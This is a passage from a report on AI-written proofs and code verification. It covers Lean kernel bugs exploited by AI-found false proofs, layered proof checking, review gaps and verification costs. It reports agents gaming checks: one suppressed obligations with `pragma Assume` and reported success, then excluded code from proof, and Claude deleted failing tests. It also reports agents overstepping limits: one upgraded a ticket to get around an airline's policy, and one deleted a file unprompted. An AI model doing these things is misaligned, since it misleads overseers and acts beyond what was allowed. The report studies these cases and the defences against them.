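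The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, with no gaps that Lean could detect. Three days later, according to the Lean developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix one hour later and released a new version of Lean the same day.

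The flaw was a missing check. Lean lets users define data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel dropped part of the definition before checking that it made sense. Lean's ordinary front end does make the check, so only a program that passes definitions directly to the kernel could exploit the flaw. The developers stress that the fault was in the implementation, not in the logic.

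The disproof also got past a second checker. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, made the check that the official kernel lacked, but a version only a week old had an unrelated bug. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was public about a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the kernel, suggested instead that models had become strong enough to find the kernel bug at about that time. If Kumar's model did use the report, every published fix to a checker also helps anyone trying to fool a copy that hasn't been updated.

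A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported the faulty code from it. Two checkers in different languages are therefore not independent if one is a translation of the other.

The bug prompted a wider search. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, which appeared on 10 August, list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five bugs, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof pass even the strictest checking procedure Lean then recommended, unless the user added an external checker such as nanoda.

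In May, Klaus and colleagues wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. This holds only if the kernel is sound, and within three months it turned out not to be. In September, Ho and colleagues listed the kernel's soundness among the things they trust. Nothing suggests that either group's theorems are false. A kernel bug of this kind matters only for a proof that uses it, and a proof about modular arithmetic does not need to define strange data types.

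A false proof can be accepted even without a kernel bug. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result, which is much faster than calculating inside the logic but is safe only if the compiled code agrees with the logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which they disagreed. When a low-level Lean function was used to extract one character from an extremely distant position in a text, its logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits engineers found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean team fixed the associated memory fault in about three hours and the mismatch in five days. SymCrypt's trusted base includes two tactics that depend on compiled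 code in this way, although this function has little to do with cryptography.

Solvers are usually much larger than kernels, and many verification tools accept their results without checking them. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a simple example of a solver error. The company was testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs when cvc5 reported that the equation 2a + b = 4 has no solution, although a = 2 and b = 0 is one.

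The solver treated b + 2a as a two-digit binary number. The largest such number is 3, so it ruled out a sum of 4. That would be right if a and b had to be 0 or 1, but the problem didn't require that. The code checked whether they were binary digits, but a few lines too late. TBTL fixed this by moving six lines, and the cvc5 project merged the fix in February 2026.

When a solver wrongly reports that there is no counterexample, the verifier declares a faulty program correct. Most tools lack a second check to catch this error, such as the small proof checker in the proposed Linux patches for eBPF.

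### Bugs next to the proven code

lean-zip is an implementation of zlib, the widely used compression format, that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean without human help. One of its main theorems says that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break it.

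The experimenter gave the code to a Claude agent, along with standard tools for finding memory errors. All theorems and documentation had been stripped out first, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude wrote 48 hostile files by hand and ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory fault in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

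- The *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for memory, could overflow. To store n bytes, it requests 24 + n bytes from the system. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then has a buffer of 23 bytes that it believes to be enormous. This affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a repair was pending when the post came out.
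- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size stated in the file. A tiny file claiming to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The usual `unzip` program compares the stated size with the actual file first. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip.

The result is good evidence for Lean, but perhaps weaker evidence for the theorems than it first appears. The archive reader had no theorems, and it also had no memory faults of its own. Lean as a language prevents most of them, much as Rust does. The theorems add a guarantee that the data comes back intact, which a search for memory faults does not test.

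Researchers saw the same pattern long before agents wrote code. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but found some in its front end, which was unverified at the time. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

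Philipp's collection has such a boundary too. His agents' programs get their random numbers from Linux and exchange data through network sockets, and SPARK cannot model either. The agents put this code in separate units that GNATprove skips. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program calls these units as their contracts require, but assumes that the units do what the contracts say. If the random source returned the same numbers every time, an attacker could predict the keys, and GNATprove would still prove all 49,280 obligations.

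### Why an AI author changes the risk

A human expert who proves that a kernel is sound, or that a file system never loses data, rarely comes across a bug in the proof assistant, because she is writing down an argument she already has in mind. She would probably notice if the checker accepted something absurd. An agent tries proofs until one passes, so, as with the eBPF verifier, it may find one that passes only because of a bug in the checker.

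An agent is also more likely than a person to hit a gap in the checker, because it makes many more attempts. Suppose one proof attempt in a million hits a gap. A person might make a few thousand attempts in a career. An agent that makes 20 attempts at each of 49,280 obligations makes about a million, so it should expect to hit the gap about once. In practice the risk is higher, because the attempts are not spread evenly. An agent soon finishes with most obligations that are true and provable but keeps trying the ones that are very hard or false, and it can prove a false one only through a gap.

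The Lean Language Reference therefore divides proofs into "honest" and "malicious", and classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The label indicates the protection a user needs, regardless of any intent behind the proof.

Agents usually find a much easier way to get a false proof accepted than exploiting a kernel bug. SPARK has an instruction, `pragma Assume`, that makes GNATprove treat a statement as true without proof. It is meant for facts the tool cannot establish, such as what a piece of hardware does. In the first attempt at ML-KEM, Philipp's agent could not prove some of its obligations, so it suppressed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. An agent could do the same with the faulty `reduce` by inserting "assume that the result is less than Q" just before the end. GNATprove would then report that the result is always less than Q, but the function would still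 return Q for one input.

Philipp noticed this in review and calls it *specification gaming*, which means passing a check by weakening the specification or adding assumptions instead of making the code right. He added a rule against it to the instructions that the agent reads before each task. The agent stopped using `pragma Assume` this way, but later began marking code with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places without justification. This marking excludes code from proof. Philipp could not ban it because the socket code needs it, so he relied on written rules and his own review. He also reports that an earlier system, AlphaVerus, had the same problem.

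The second trick is harder to catch than the first because excluded code produces no obligations. The tool correctly reports that every obligation was proved, so a supervisor has to notice that there are fewer obligations than there should be.

Preventing an agent from taking shortcuts works better than asking it not to. The SymCrypt project restricts what its proof-writing agents may change, so an agent can still fail to find a proof, but it can't make the theorem easier.

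### Checking a proof again

Lean's developers have built up a series of checks, each of which protects against something that the previous ones miss.

In the first, ordinary check, the editor shows a mark when the kernel has accepted the theorem. This guards against faulty tactics, but the mark appears even if the proof uses an unproved lemma from another file. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it then treats the unproved statement as an axiom.

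An *axiom audit* exposes this by listing, with a single command, every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard in Lean, and any other needs an explanation. The audit also shows when a proof has relied on compiled code, so it immediately exposes the Trail of Bits proof of Fermat's theorem. It can also change reported results, as the lower scores under Lwin's stricter rule showed. Some added axioms are legitimate, such as those representing a known result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

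The next step is to *replay* the proof in a clean process, because a tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs and passes each one through the kernel. However, it assumes the stored files are correctly formatted, and the user has to build the project first, which runs the author's code and could let a determined attacker take over the machine.

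For proofs from untrusted authors, Lean recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a file that the proof's author cannot change. Comparator builds the author's files in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which cannot run code. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem is the one the user specified and checks the proof with the kernel. According to Lean's page for the tool, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can enable nanoda as a second kernel.

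The last defence is to use several independent kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It took 20 to 50% longer than the original and could check all of mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, so checking a proof again takes little time compared with finding it. Because Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean, he could also begin to prove it correct. By June 2026 the Lean FRO named four kernels and ran a site where anyone could submit another and compare results.

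The table shows the first of these checks that stops each kind of failure.

| What goes wrong | First check that stops it |
|---|---|
| A tactic has a bug and builds an invalid proof | The kernel |
| A lemma in another file has no proof | Axiom audit |
| Compiled code disagrees with the logic (the Fermat "proof") | Axiom audit |
| A tactic records a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Replay in a clean process |
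| An imported file changes what the theorem statement means | Comparator with a locked statement |
| The kernel omits a check (the Collatz "disproof") | An independent kernel, kept up to date |
| The statement does not say what people meant | None of them |

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but the Collatz case shows that it is weaker against someone who searches for bugs, because one proof can exploit different bugs in different kernels. The Lean (2026) notes on the July fix therefore tell anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Even so, an attacker now has to find unrepaired bugs in both kernels that the same proof can exploit, and each additional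 kernel makes that harder.

### A proof that only machines can check

These defences had their biggest test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. One person reading 100 lines an hour would need about 85 working years to finish it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

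One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Their statement, which appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four grounds:

1. The theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
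3. Two separate tools, comparator and one called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in mathlib.
4. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, among them the official kernel, con-leche, another called con-ron, and others that third parties had written in various programming languages.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds details from a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. The main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Someone also rebuilt the whole project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical file of 61.5 billion bytes.

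con-leche and con-ron go further than the checkers available in July, because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs assume that ordinary set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians accept. They also deal with the worry that Lean's logic, as opposed to its code, might contain a contradiction. Some trust remains, since a program also had to check the proofs about con-leche and con-ron, and every checker runs on a compiler and a processor. But one fault would have had to mislead different programs, in different languages, on many people's machines, all in the same direction. It is hard to see how that could happen by accident, and with the statement locked and the proof reduced to plain data, there is not much left for a deliberate trick to work with.

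People can rely on a proof that nobody understands, provided that the statement it proves is short and people have examined that statement carefully. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. That is a loss for mathematicians, who want to know why the theorem is true, but someone who only wants to know whether a program is safe to run doesn't need the explanation.

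A theorem about software is in a worse position for a different reason, which is that the software must also be compiled and run. The trusted base for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would include only the statement and the checkers, which all this work has strengthened. For `reduce`, the same four grounds would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the Lean function returns the right remainder, but not that Aeneas translated the Rust code faithfully, that the descriptions of the processor instructions are accurate, or that the compiler worked correctly.

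The idea behind independent kernels could extend to some of those layers. Klaus and colleagues name two tools, Aeneas and Hax, that translate Rust into Lean. A team could translate the same function with both and have an agent prove that the two results always agree. A translation error would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both. As with lean4lean, this helps only where the two tools do not share the faulty code.

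## How much generated code is verified, and what closing the gap would cost

An agent can now prove some kinds of program correct for a few dollars a line, and a careful user can check that the proof is valid. But very little of the code that AI models write comes with a proof, and often no person has read it closely either.

### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%. Both companies sell AI models and produced their own figures, possibly using different methods. The share has clearly grown fast, though. In February 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) still cited 25 to 30% as the share reported by Google and Microsoft, which may already have been out of date.

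The visible share is smaller in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 GitHub repositories that belong to AI developers or deal with AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging, showed traces of AI use. The true share must be higher, because developers can paste in a model's code without leaving a trace.

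The best evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%.

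These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers did more work than before but did not keep up. The number of pull requests on which a person wrote at least one review comment rose from 39 to about 65, but their share of the total fell from 39% to 21%.

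The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and those who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that such measures miss many defects. For example, developers won't undo a change because of a security hole they haven't found.

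*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories, and 61% of them had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments.

Some changes are too large for anyone to read. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript applications. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to port all 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun. According to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model fees would have been about $165,000 at list prices. The change added 1,009,272 lines. One person reading 100 lines an hour would need about five working years to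 read them.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he mostly relied on other checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on each operating system, also had to pass in full. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and broke), all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 older bugs. That seems like a very good result for a rewrite of this size, and it involved no formal proof of what Bun does.

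### How much verified code there is

Three well-known projects give a rough idea of how much verified code exists. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines, SymCrypt's verified Rust code has 16,680 and Philipp's collection of agent-written security software has 77,700, for a total of about 103,000. At its peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute, the Bun port would have matched that total in about 80 minutes, though Sumner adds that none of the port's code worked yet. Philipp's code makes up three quarters of the total, and the proofs for most of it establish only that it does not crash.

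This sum is far from complete. It omits the CompCert compiler, the core of Signal's library, and programs written in SPARK for aircraft and defence. The SPARK programs could add a lot. But Kleppmann considers formal methods uncommon even among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices, so a full count would probably still be tiny compared with the amount of code AI models write.

Most verified code is in small components that many other programs depend on. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has verified Cedar, which decides whether a user may access a given resource. Slides from Lean's developers describe SampCert, which generates the random noise that another AWS service adds to statistics to protect individuals' privacy. SampCert's proof has over 12,000 lines, and the verified code is more than twice as fast as a common alternative at one of its main tasks. The team behind Google's zerocopy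 library is working on proofs for the parts of Rust programs that bypass the compiler's memory checks.

A count of lines understates how much verified code is used, because a line in a widely used encryption library runs on a huge number of devices, while one in an internal sales report may run once a month. Even so, most of what people do with software relies on code that has not been formally verified.

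### How often unverified code is insecure

Veracode, which sells code security tools, has tested more than 100 models on 80 small programming tasks that can each be done securely or insecurely. In its first report, the models' code contained a known type of vulnerability 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the figure at 44%, even though models now produce syntactically correct code almost every time.

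Newer models do slightly better at most. Of the 11 that Veracode added in 2026, six passed 50 to 53% of the security tests, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an article by a Veracode executive in Digitalisation World, had already reported 70% or more for the reasoning versions of the older GPT-5, so the top score has not risen. A difference of two points is less than two tasks out of 80. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, and the others 51%. Larger models did barely better than small ones, and coding models did no better than general ones. Veracode published these results in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

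The average also depends heavily on which flaws one tests for:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses an algorithm that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs code that another user typed in | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's input forges entries in a log file | 12% |

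A test of only the first two would have averaged 85%, and a test of only the last two 13.5%. Veracode's results also can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do, because that would require giving people the same 80 tasks. They do clearly show that models often leave well-known security holes in code that looks fine and runs, though Veracode has an obvious interest in saying so.

A proof that a program has no run-time errors would not reveal any of the four flaws, because none of them makes the program crash. But the last two are failures of information flow, and one rule can cover a whole class of programs by forbidding any text from a user to reach a web page or a log until a particular function has made it harmless. A proof that a program follows this rule could exclude such flaws even if the program has no other specification.

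### What it would cost to prove Bun

If proving costs $3 a line, in keeping with Ho and colleagues' estimate for cryptographic code, verifying the Rust version of Bun, which has grown to about 780,000 lines, would cost about $2.3 million. The 535,496 lines of Zig would cost about $1.6 million, but the Rust version is the one someone would want to verify.

The port itself cost about 21 cents per line of Rust. De Moura describes a C compiler written by Anthropic's agents that cost almost the same per line, at under $20,000 for 100,000 lines. At these rates, proving a line costs about 14 times as much as writing it. At seL4's $460 a line, verifying Bun would cost about $360 million, which is too much to consider.

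The estimate of $2.3 million could easily be too low. The $3 rate comes from cryptography, where teams can copy the specification from a published standard. Some of Bun's parts have standards too, such as the parser for JSON, a common data format. But many others imitate Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and their only full specification is Node.js's own behavior.

Even reading the specifications would be a big job. If they had the same average ratio to the code as SymCrypt's, they would be about 132,000 lines long, and a reviewer covering 100 lines an hour would need 1,300 hours. If they were half as long as the code, as they are for SymCrypt's HMAC and HKDF functions, reviewing them would take about 4,000 hours, or two working years. Somebody would first have to write them and decide every case where Bun's users want different things.

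In a port, the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. But to make the two programs provably equivalent, Claude would have had to reproduce the 128 bugs that the new version fixes.

Bun is also harder to reason about than cryptography because it does many things at once and calls large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that executes the JavaScript. Aeneas cannot translate such code, so no budget would currently be enough to produce this proof with the SymCrypt tools.

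But proofs are getting cheaper. On seven hard SymCrypt proofs, Claude Opus 5 cost 2.5 times less than Opus 4.8, and another improvement of that size would reduce the cost of verifying Bun to about $900,000. De Moura also argues that verification is not purely a cost, because verified code could cut the time it takes to certify software for aircraft, cars or medical devices from years to weeks. This may be true, but he doesn't give an example of it happening.

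Bun would probably cost more to verify. Cheaper models help with the proofs, but people would still have to decide what the program is supposed to do.

Another obstacle, Kleppmann points out, is that developers don't pay for most of the harm their bugs do. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, so $2.3 million spread over one month's downloads is about ten cents each. That might well be worth it for users as a group, but Bun's owner would pay it and users would get most of the benefit.

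### Repairing proofs after changes

The figures so far are for proving a program once, but programs change, and a proof about one version does not cover the next.

The code base of the company that He and colleagues studied grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. At $3 a line, proving just the additional 2.5 million lines would cost $7.5 million. But developers mostly edit existing code. They opened 196,212 pull requests in 28 months, with a median size of 66 lines for AI-authored ones and 41 for the others. Even if each had changed only 41 lines, proving the 8 million changed lines would cost $24 million, or about $10 million a year. If the company has 500 engineers who cost $200,000 a year each, that is a tenth of what it spends on them. The real figure would be higher, because a few very large changes raise the average well above the median.

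It is hard to say how far the cost per changed line would differ from $3, because a small edit may leave every proof intact or break an invariant that a hundred proofs use.

Proofs can also break when the code does not change. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searches for proofs differently and could no longer find some of them. De Moura gives this brittleness as a reason to prefer Lean to solver-based tools. He knows the problem well because he built Z3, one of the best-known solvers, but he later started Lean and so has a stake in it. Lean proofs can break too, when a library or tactic changes.

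Agents seem to be good at this kind of repair. Ochem had put the job off for years because he expected it to take several days. With a few high-level hints, an agent finished it in about an hour, then simplified the proofs so that the prover's time limit could drop from 600 seconds to 120. This is one small case, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. But the task suits an agent because the old specification and most of the reasoning are already in the code, and the prover shows which steps no longer work.

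The harder case is when a proof breaks because the latest change introduced a bug. Keles argues in a blog post that a prover gives poor guidance here, since failing to find a proof does not show that the statement is false. An agent may spend hours trying to prove something untrue. Random testing can help by finding an input on which the statement fails, which is why the testing tool QuickChick is among the most popular packages for the proof assistant Rocq. A team that lets agents repair proofs every night also has to stop them from changing the theorem to fit the bug.

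### Cheaper ways to cover more code

One option between testing alone and proving everything is to use a *memory-safe language*, in which the compiler or the runtime prevents most memory errors. Sumner moved Bun to Rust for this reason. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects the first two and inserts the clean-up code, which prevents most cases of the third. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used to take 6,745 MB of memory and now takes 609 MB.

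The compiler's protection does not cover code in `unsafe` blocks, which Bun needs in order to call its C and C++ libraries. In one draft, Claude passed a data pipe to a C library to close. The library closes pipes after a short delay and needs the memory until then, but Rust would have freed it immediately. The compiler did not flag the error, but a copy of Claude acting as reviewer caught it. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are in `unsafe` blocks. According to the slides from Lean's developers, about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software come from unsafe code, so these lines would be good ones to prove first. Proving them at $3 a line would cost $81,000. However, the proofs would have to assume that the C and C++ libraries behave as described, and would often depend on the safe code around each block.

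Another option is to prove a weak property of the whole program, such as the absence of run-time errors, which requires far fewer proof obligations. In Philipp's collection, the fully specified hash map has 2.8 obligations per line of code, while the chat client, for which he proved only the absence of run-time errors, has 0.23, about a twelfth as many. If cost is proportional to the number of obligations, it would fall from $3 to 25 cents a line, and proving this for Bun would cost about $195,000, not much more than the port. This is a crude guess, since obligations vary a lot in difficulty.

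Sumner describes four of the port's regressions in detail, and they show how much this would buy:

- Reading text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program, because the Rust function insists on an even number where the old one ignored the extra byte.
- A table of file names was too small, and large projects ran into an old off-by-one error that crashed the program.
- The Rust compiler removed a step that updates web pages during development, because Claude had put it inside a check that exists only in test builds.
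- A command that lists packages printed `oxfmtr` instead of `oxfmt`.

A proof that Bun never crashes would have ruled out the first two. Ruling out the other two requires someone to specify how page updates work and what the list should look like.

A third option is to prove a small core and test everything else against it. Keles calls this verification-guided development. A team writes the same component twice, once as a simple, slow version that is proven correct and once as the fast version that customers use. A test program then feeds both the same random inputs and checks that the results agree. AWS developed Cedar this way. The team can optimise the fast code freely because the method needs no proof about it.

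With the wrong constant, the `reduce` function disagrees with the plain remainder on one of the 6,658 allowed inputs, and a million random comparisons would almost certainly find it. If the two versions disagreed on only one input out of 2^64, the same test would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who read the code might find it.

The table compares the costs for Bun. All figures except the first assume a rate of $3 a line, reduced to 25 cents for run-time errors.

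| Option | Rough cost for Bun | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Port to a memory-safe language | $165,000 (done) | Faults in unsafe code, crashes, wrong results |
| Prove the unsafe lines | $81,000 | Faults in the C and C++ libraries, crashes, wrong results |
| Prove that there are no run-time errors | $195,000 | Faults in the C and C++ libraries, wrong results |
| Prove functional correctness | $2.3 million, plus specifications | Faults in the specifications and the libraries |

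The options in the middle rows look like much better value than the one in the last row, because they cost less and don't require a specification of what Bun is supposed to do.

### Will proof become ordinary?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected agents to take over writing proofs within a few years, after which nobody would need to look at AI-generated code, just as nobody looks at the machine code a compiler produces. He thought the main remaining obstacle would be getting people to realise that formal verification had become practical.

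De Moura's more detailed plan is to rebuild the software that everything else depends on, with proofs, and make it free for anyone to use. Cryptography would come first, along with basic libraries, storage engines such as SQLite, programs that read common data formats, and compilers. A proof about such a component would benefit every program that uses it. He also argues that components proven against a shared specification are still correct when combined, while components that each pass their own tests may fail together. This is true for whatever the specification covers, but not where proven code meets unproven code.

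His first example was lean-zip. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and the proof was 32,000 lines long, even though the requirement fits in one sentence. Most requirements in ordinary software are longer.

Investors are backing the optimists. According to The Indian Express, the verification company Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, when it was a year old and had about 20 employees. At $3 a line, $200 million would pay for proofs of about 67 million lines of code, if specifications for that code already existed.

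Will Wilson of Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues for testing in Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026). He recommends combining as many techniques as possible because no single one finds every bug, and he accepts that some kinds of problem call for proof. But he thinks testing can go much further than most people realise. He argues that undecidability theorems rely on deliberately awkward programs, whereas people write real programs for a purpose and build them so that they can change them later, which makes the bugs easier to find.

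Wilson's more original argument is that running a language model in a loop until it passes a strict check makes it behave more like older tools that generated programs from specifications. Those tools behaved like an "evil genie", delivering exactly what the user had asked for rather than what the user wanted. Language models are better because they try to guess what the user means, but Wilson thinks they lose more of this advantage as the check gets stricter. He has seen Claude delete tests it couldn't pass. An agent might also make a program's structure worse and worse just to get it through a prover.

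Some agents weakened theorems or suppressed proof obligations with `pragma Assume`, which supports Wilson against de Moura's claim that a proof, unlike a test, "cannot be gamed", but locking the specification and the list of permitted axioms prevents the crudest of these tricks. Wilson's worry about program structure is so far mostly a guess. SymCrypt avoids the problem because its agents may not change the code they are proving without permission, but this works only if the code exists before the proof.

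Keles makes a different case for testing, arguing that some important questions have no usable mathematical model. For example, whether one program runs faster than another on a particular processor depends on hardware details that nobody has fully described. Proving the answer would be a huge project, but anyone can run both programs and time them.

Advocates of testing and advocates of proof disagree less than their slogans suggest. De Moura calls the two methods complementary, and Keles expects better tools for writing specifications to help both groups. The optimists have mostly been right about cost, and sooner than Kleppmann expected. It is still unclear how much software will ever have a specification worth proving it against.

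Proof could well become normal within a few years for the components on de Moura's list, most of which have published standards or clear definitions. Most other code that agents write will probably be in a memory-safe language, tested heavily, and checked by tools that automatically prove a few general properties. A company could change that by making its agents ask what the software should do before they write it, but the company in He and colleagues' paper set its target in merged pull requests, so a specification counts toward the target only if someone merges it.

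## Code that an agent writes and runs within one task

People keep programs like SymCrypt and Bun for years, so there is time to prove something about them, and many users share the benefit. But a lot of agent-written code is used only once. To tidy a folder or answer a customer, an agent writes twenty lines of script or a few tool calls and runs them seconds later on live files and accounts. At $3 a line, proving twenty lines correct would cost $60. Nobody merges or deploys this code, so any check has to happen just before it runs.

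Often nobody is watching either. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) begins with Erik Meijer, a well-known programming language designer, preparing slides alongside Claude Code. His attention slipped, and Claude Code deleted a file.

### Correct code and permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a large directory called `/shared/survey-2019` and writes a script to delete it. The specification requires the script to delete the directory and everything in it without changing any other file. The script handles strange file names and links that point outside the directory, and someone could prove that it always meets the specification. But the directory belongs to another team and the user had no right to have it deleted, so the agent should not have run the script, even though it is correct.

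Permission, unlike correctness, depends on who asked, what that person may decide, and what has happened so far, none of which is in the script. The same script would have been permitted if the other team had requested it. A script that misses half the files in the user's own cache is faulty, but the user permitted it.

*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a subtler case from a test in a simulated airline. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, if the airline itself cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is insured or in business class. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled both. Every command worked as intended, and the benchmark gave full marks because the database ended up in the expected state. The paper counts the upgrade as a workaround that the airline's policy does not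 permit.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Nobody can prove much about an arbitrary Python script in a few seconds. It becomes feasible if the agent writes in a very small language and the proof only has to show that the plan obeys certain rules. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), calls this "generate, verify, then execute". In outline:

1. People write the rules in a formal language, along with a contract for each tool that describes what it needs and what it does.
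2. The agent writes its whole plan in the small language before it calls any tool.
3. A checker turns the plan and the rules into proof obligations, and a solver looks for a case in which the plan breaks a rule.
4. If the solver shows that there is no such case, an interpreter runs exactly that plan. Otherwise the agent has to write another.

This is close to proof-carrying code, with business rules as the safety policy. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) applies the approach to a car dealer's chatbot that a customer had talked into selling a car for $1. The dealer's rules define a table of acceptable deals, and the agent's plan defines a table of deals it might make. The plan is safe if every row of its table is also in the dealer's table, so the solver looks for a row that is missing from the dealer's.

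The online shop from the section on specifications makes a fuller example. It has two rules: a refund may not exceed the price paid for the order, and an order may get only one refund. The agent has two tools. `look_up` returns an order's details, including the price paid and whether the shop has already refunded it. `refund` sends the money and marks the order as refunded. A customer writes about order 4417, and the agent proposes this plan, in which `claimed` is the amount the customer asks for:

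```
order = look_up(4417)
if order.refunded: stop
refund(4417, claimed)
```

The checker examines the plan before any tool has run, so it has to allow for every answer that `look_up` could give. The last line creates two obligations:

- The shop has not already refunded the order. The solver looks for a way to reach the last line with `order.refunded` true and finds none, because the plan would have stopped at the second line.
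- The amount is at most the price paid. The solver looks for a claim larger than the price and finds one, such as a claim of $95 on an order of $80.

The plan therefore fails, even if this particular customer is asking for exactly what she paid. The agent receives the counterexample and changes the last line:

```
refund(4417, min(claimed, order.paid))
```

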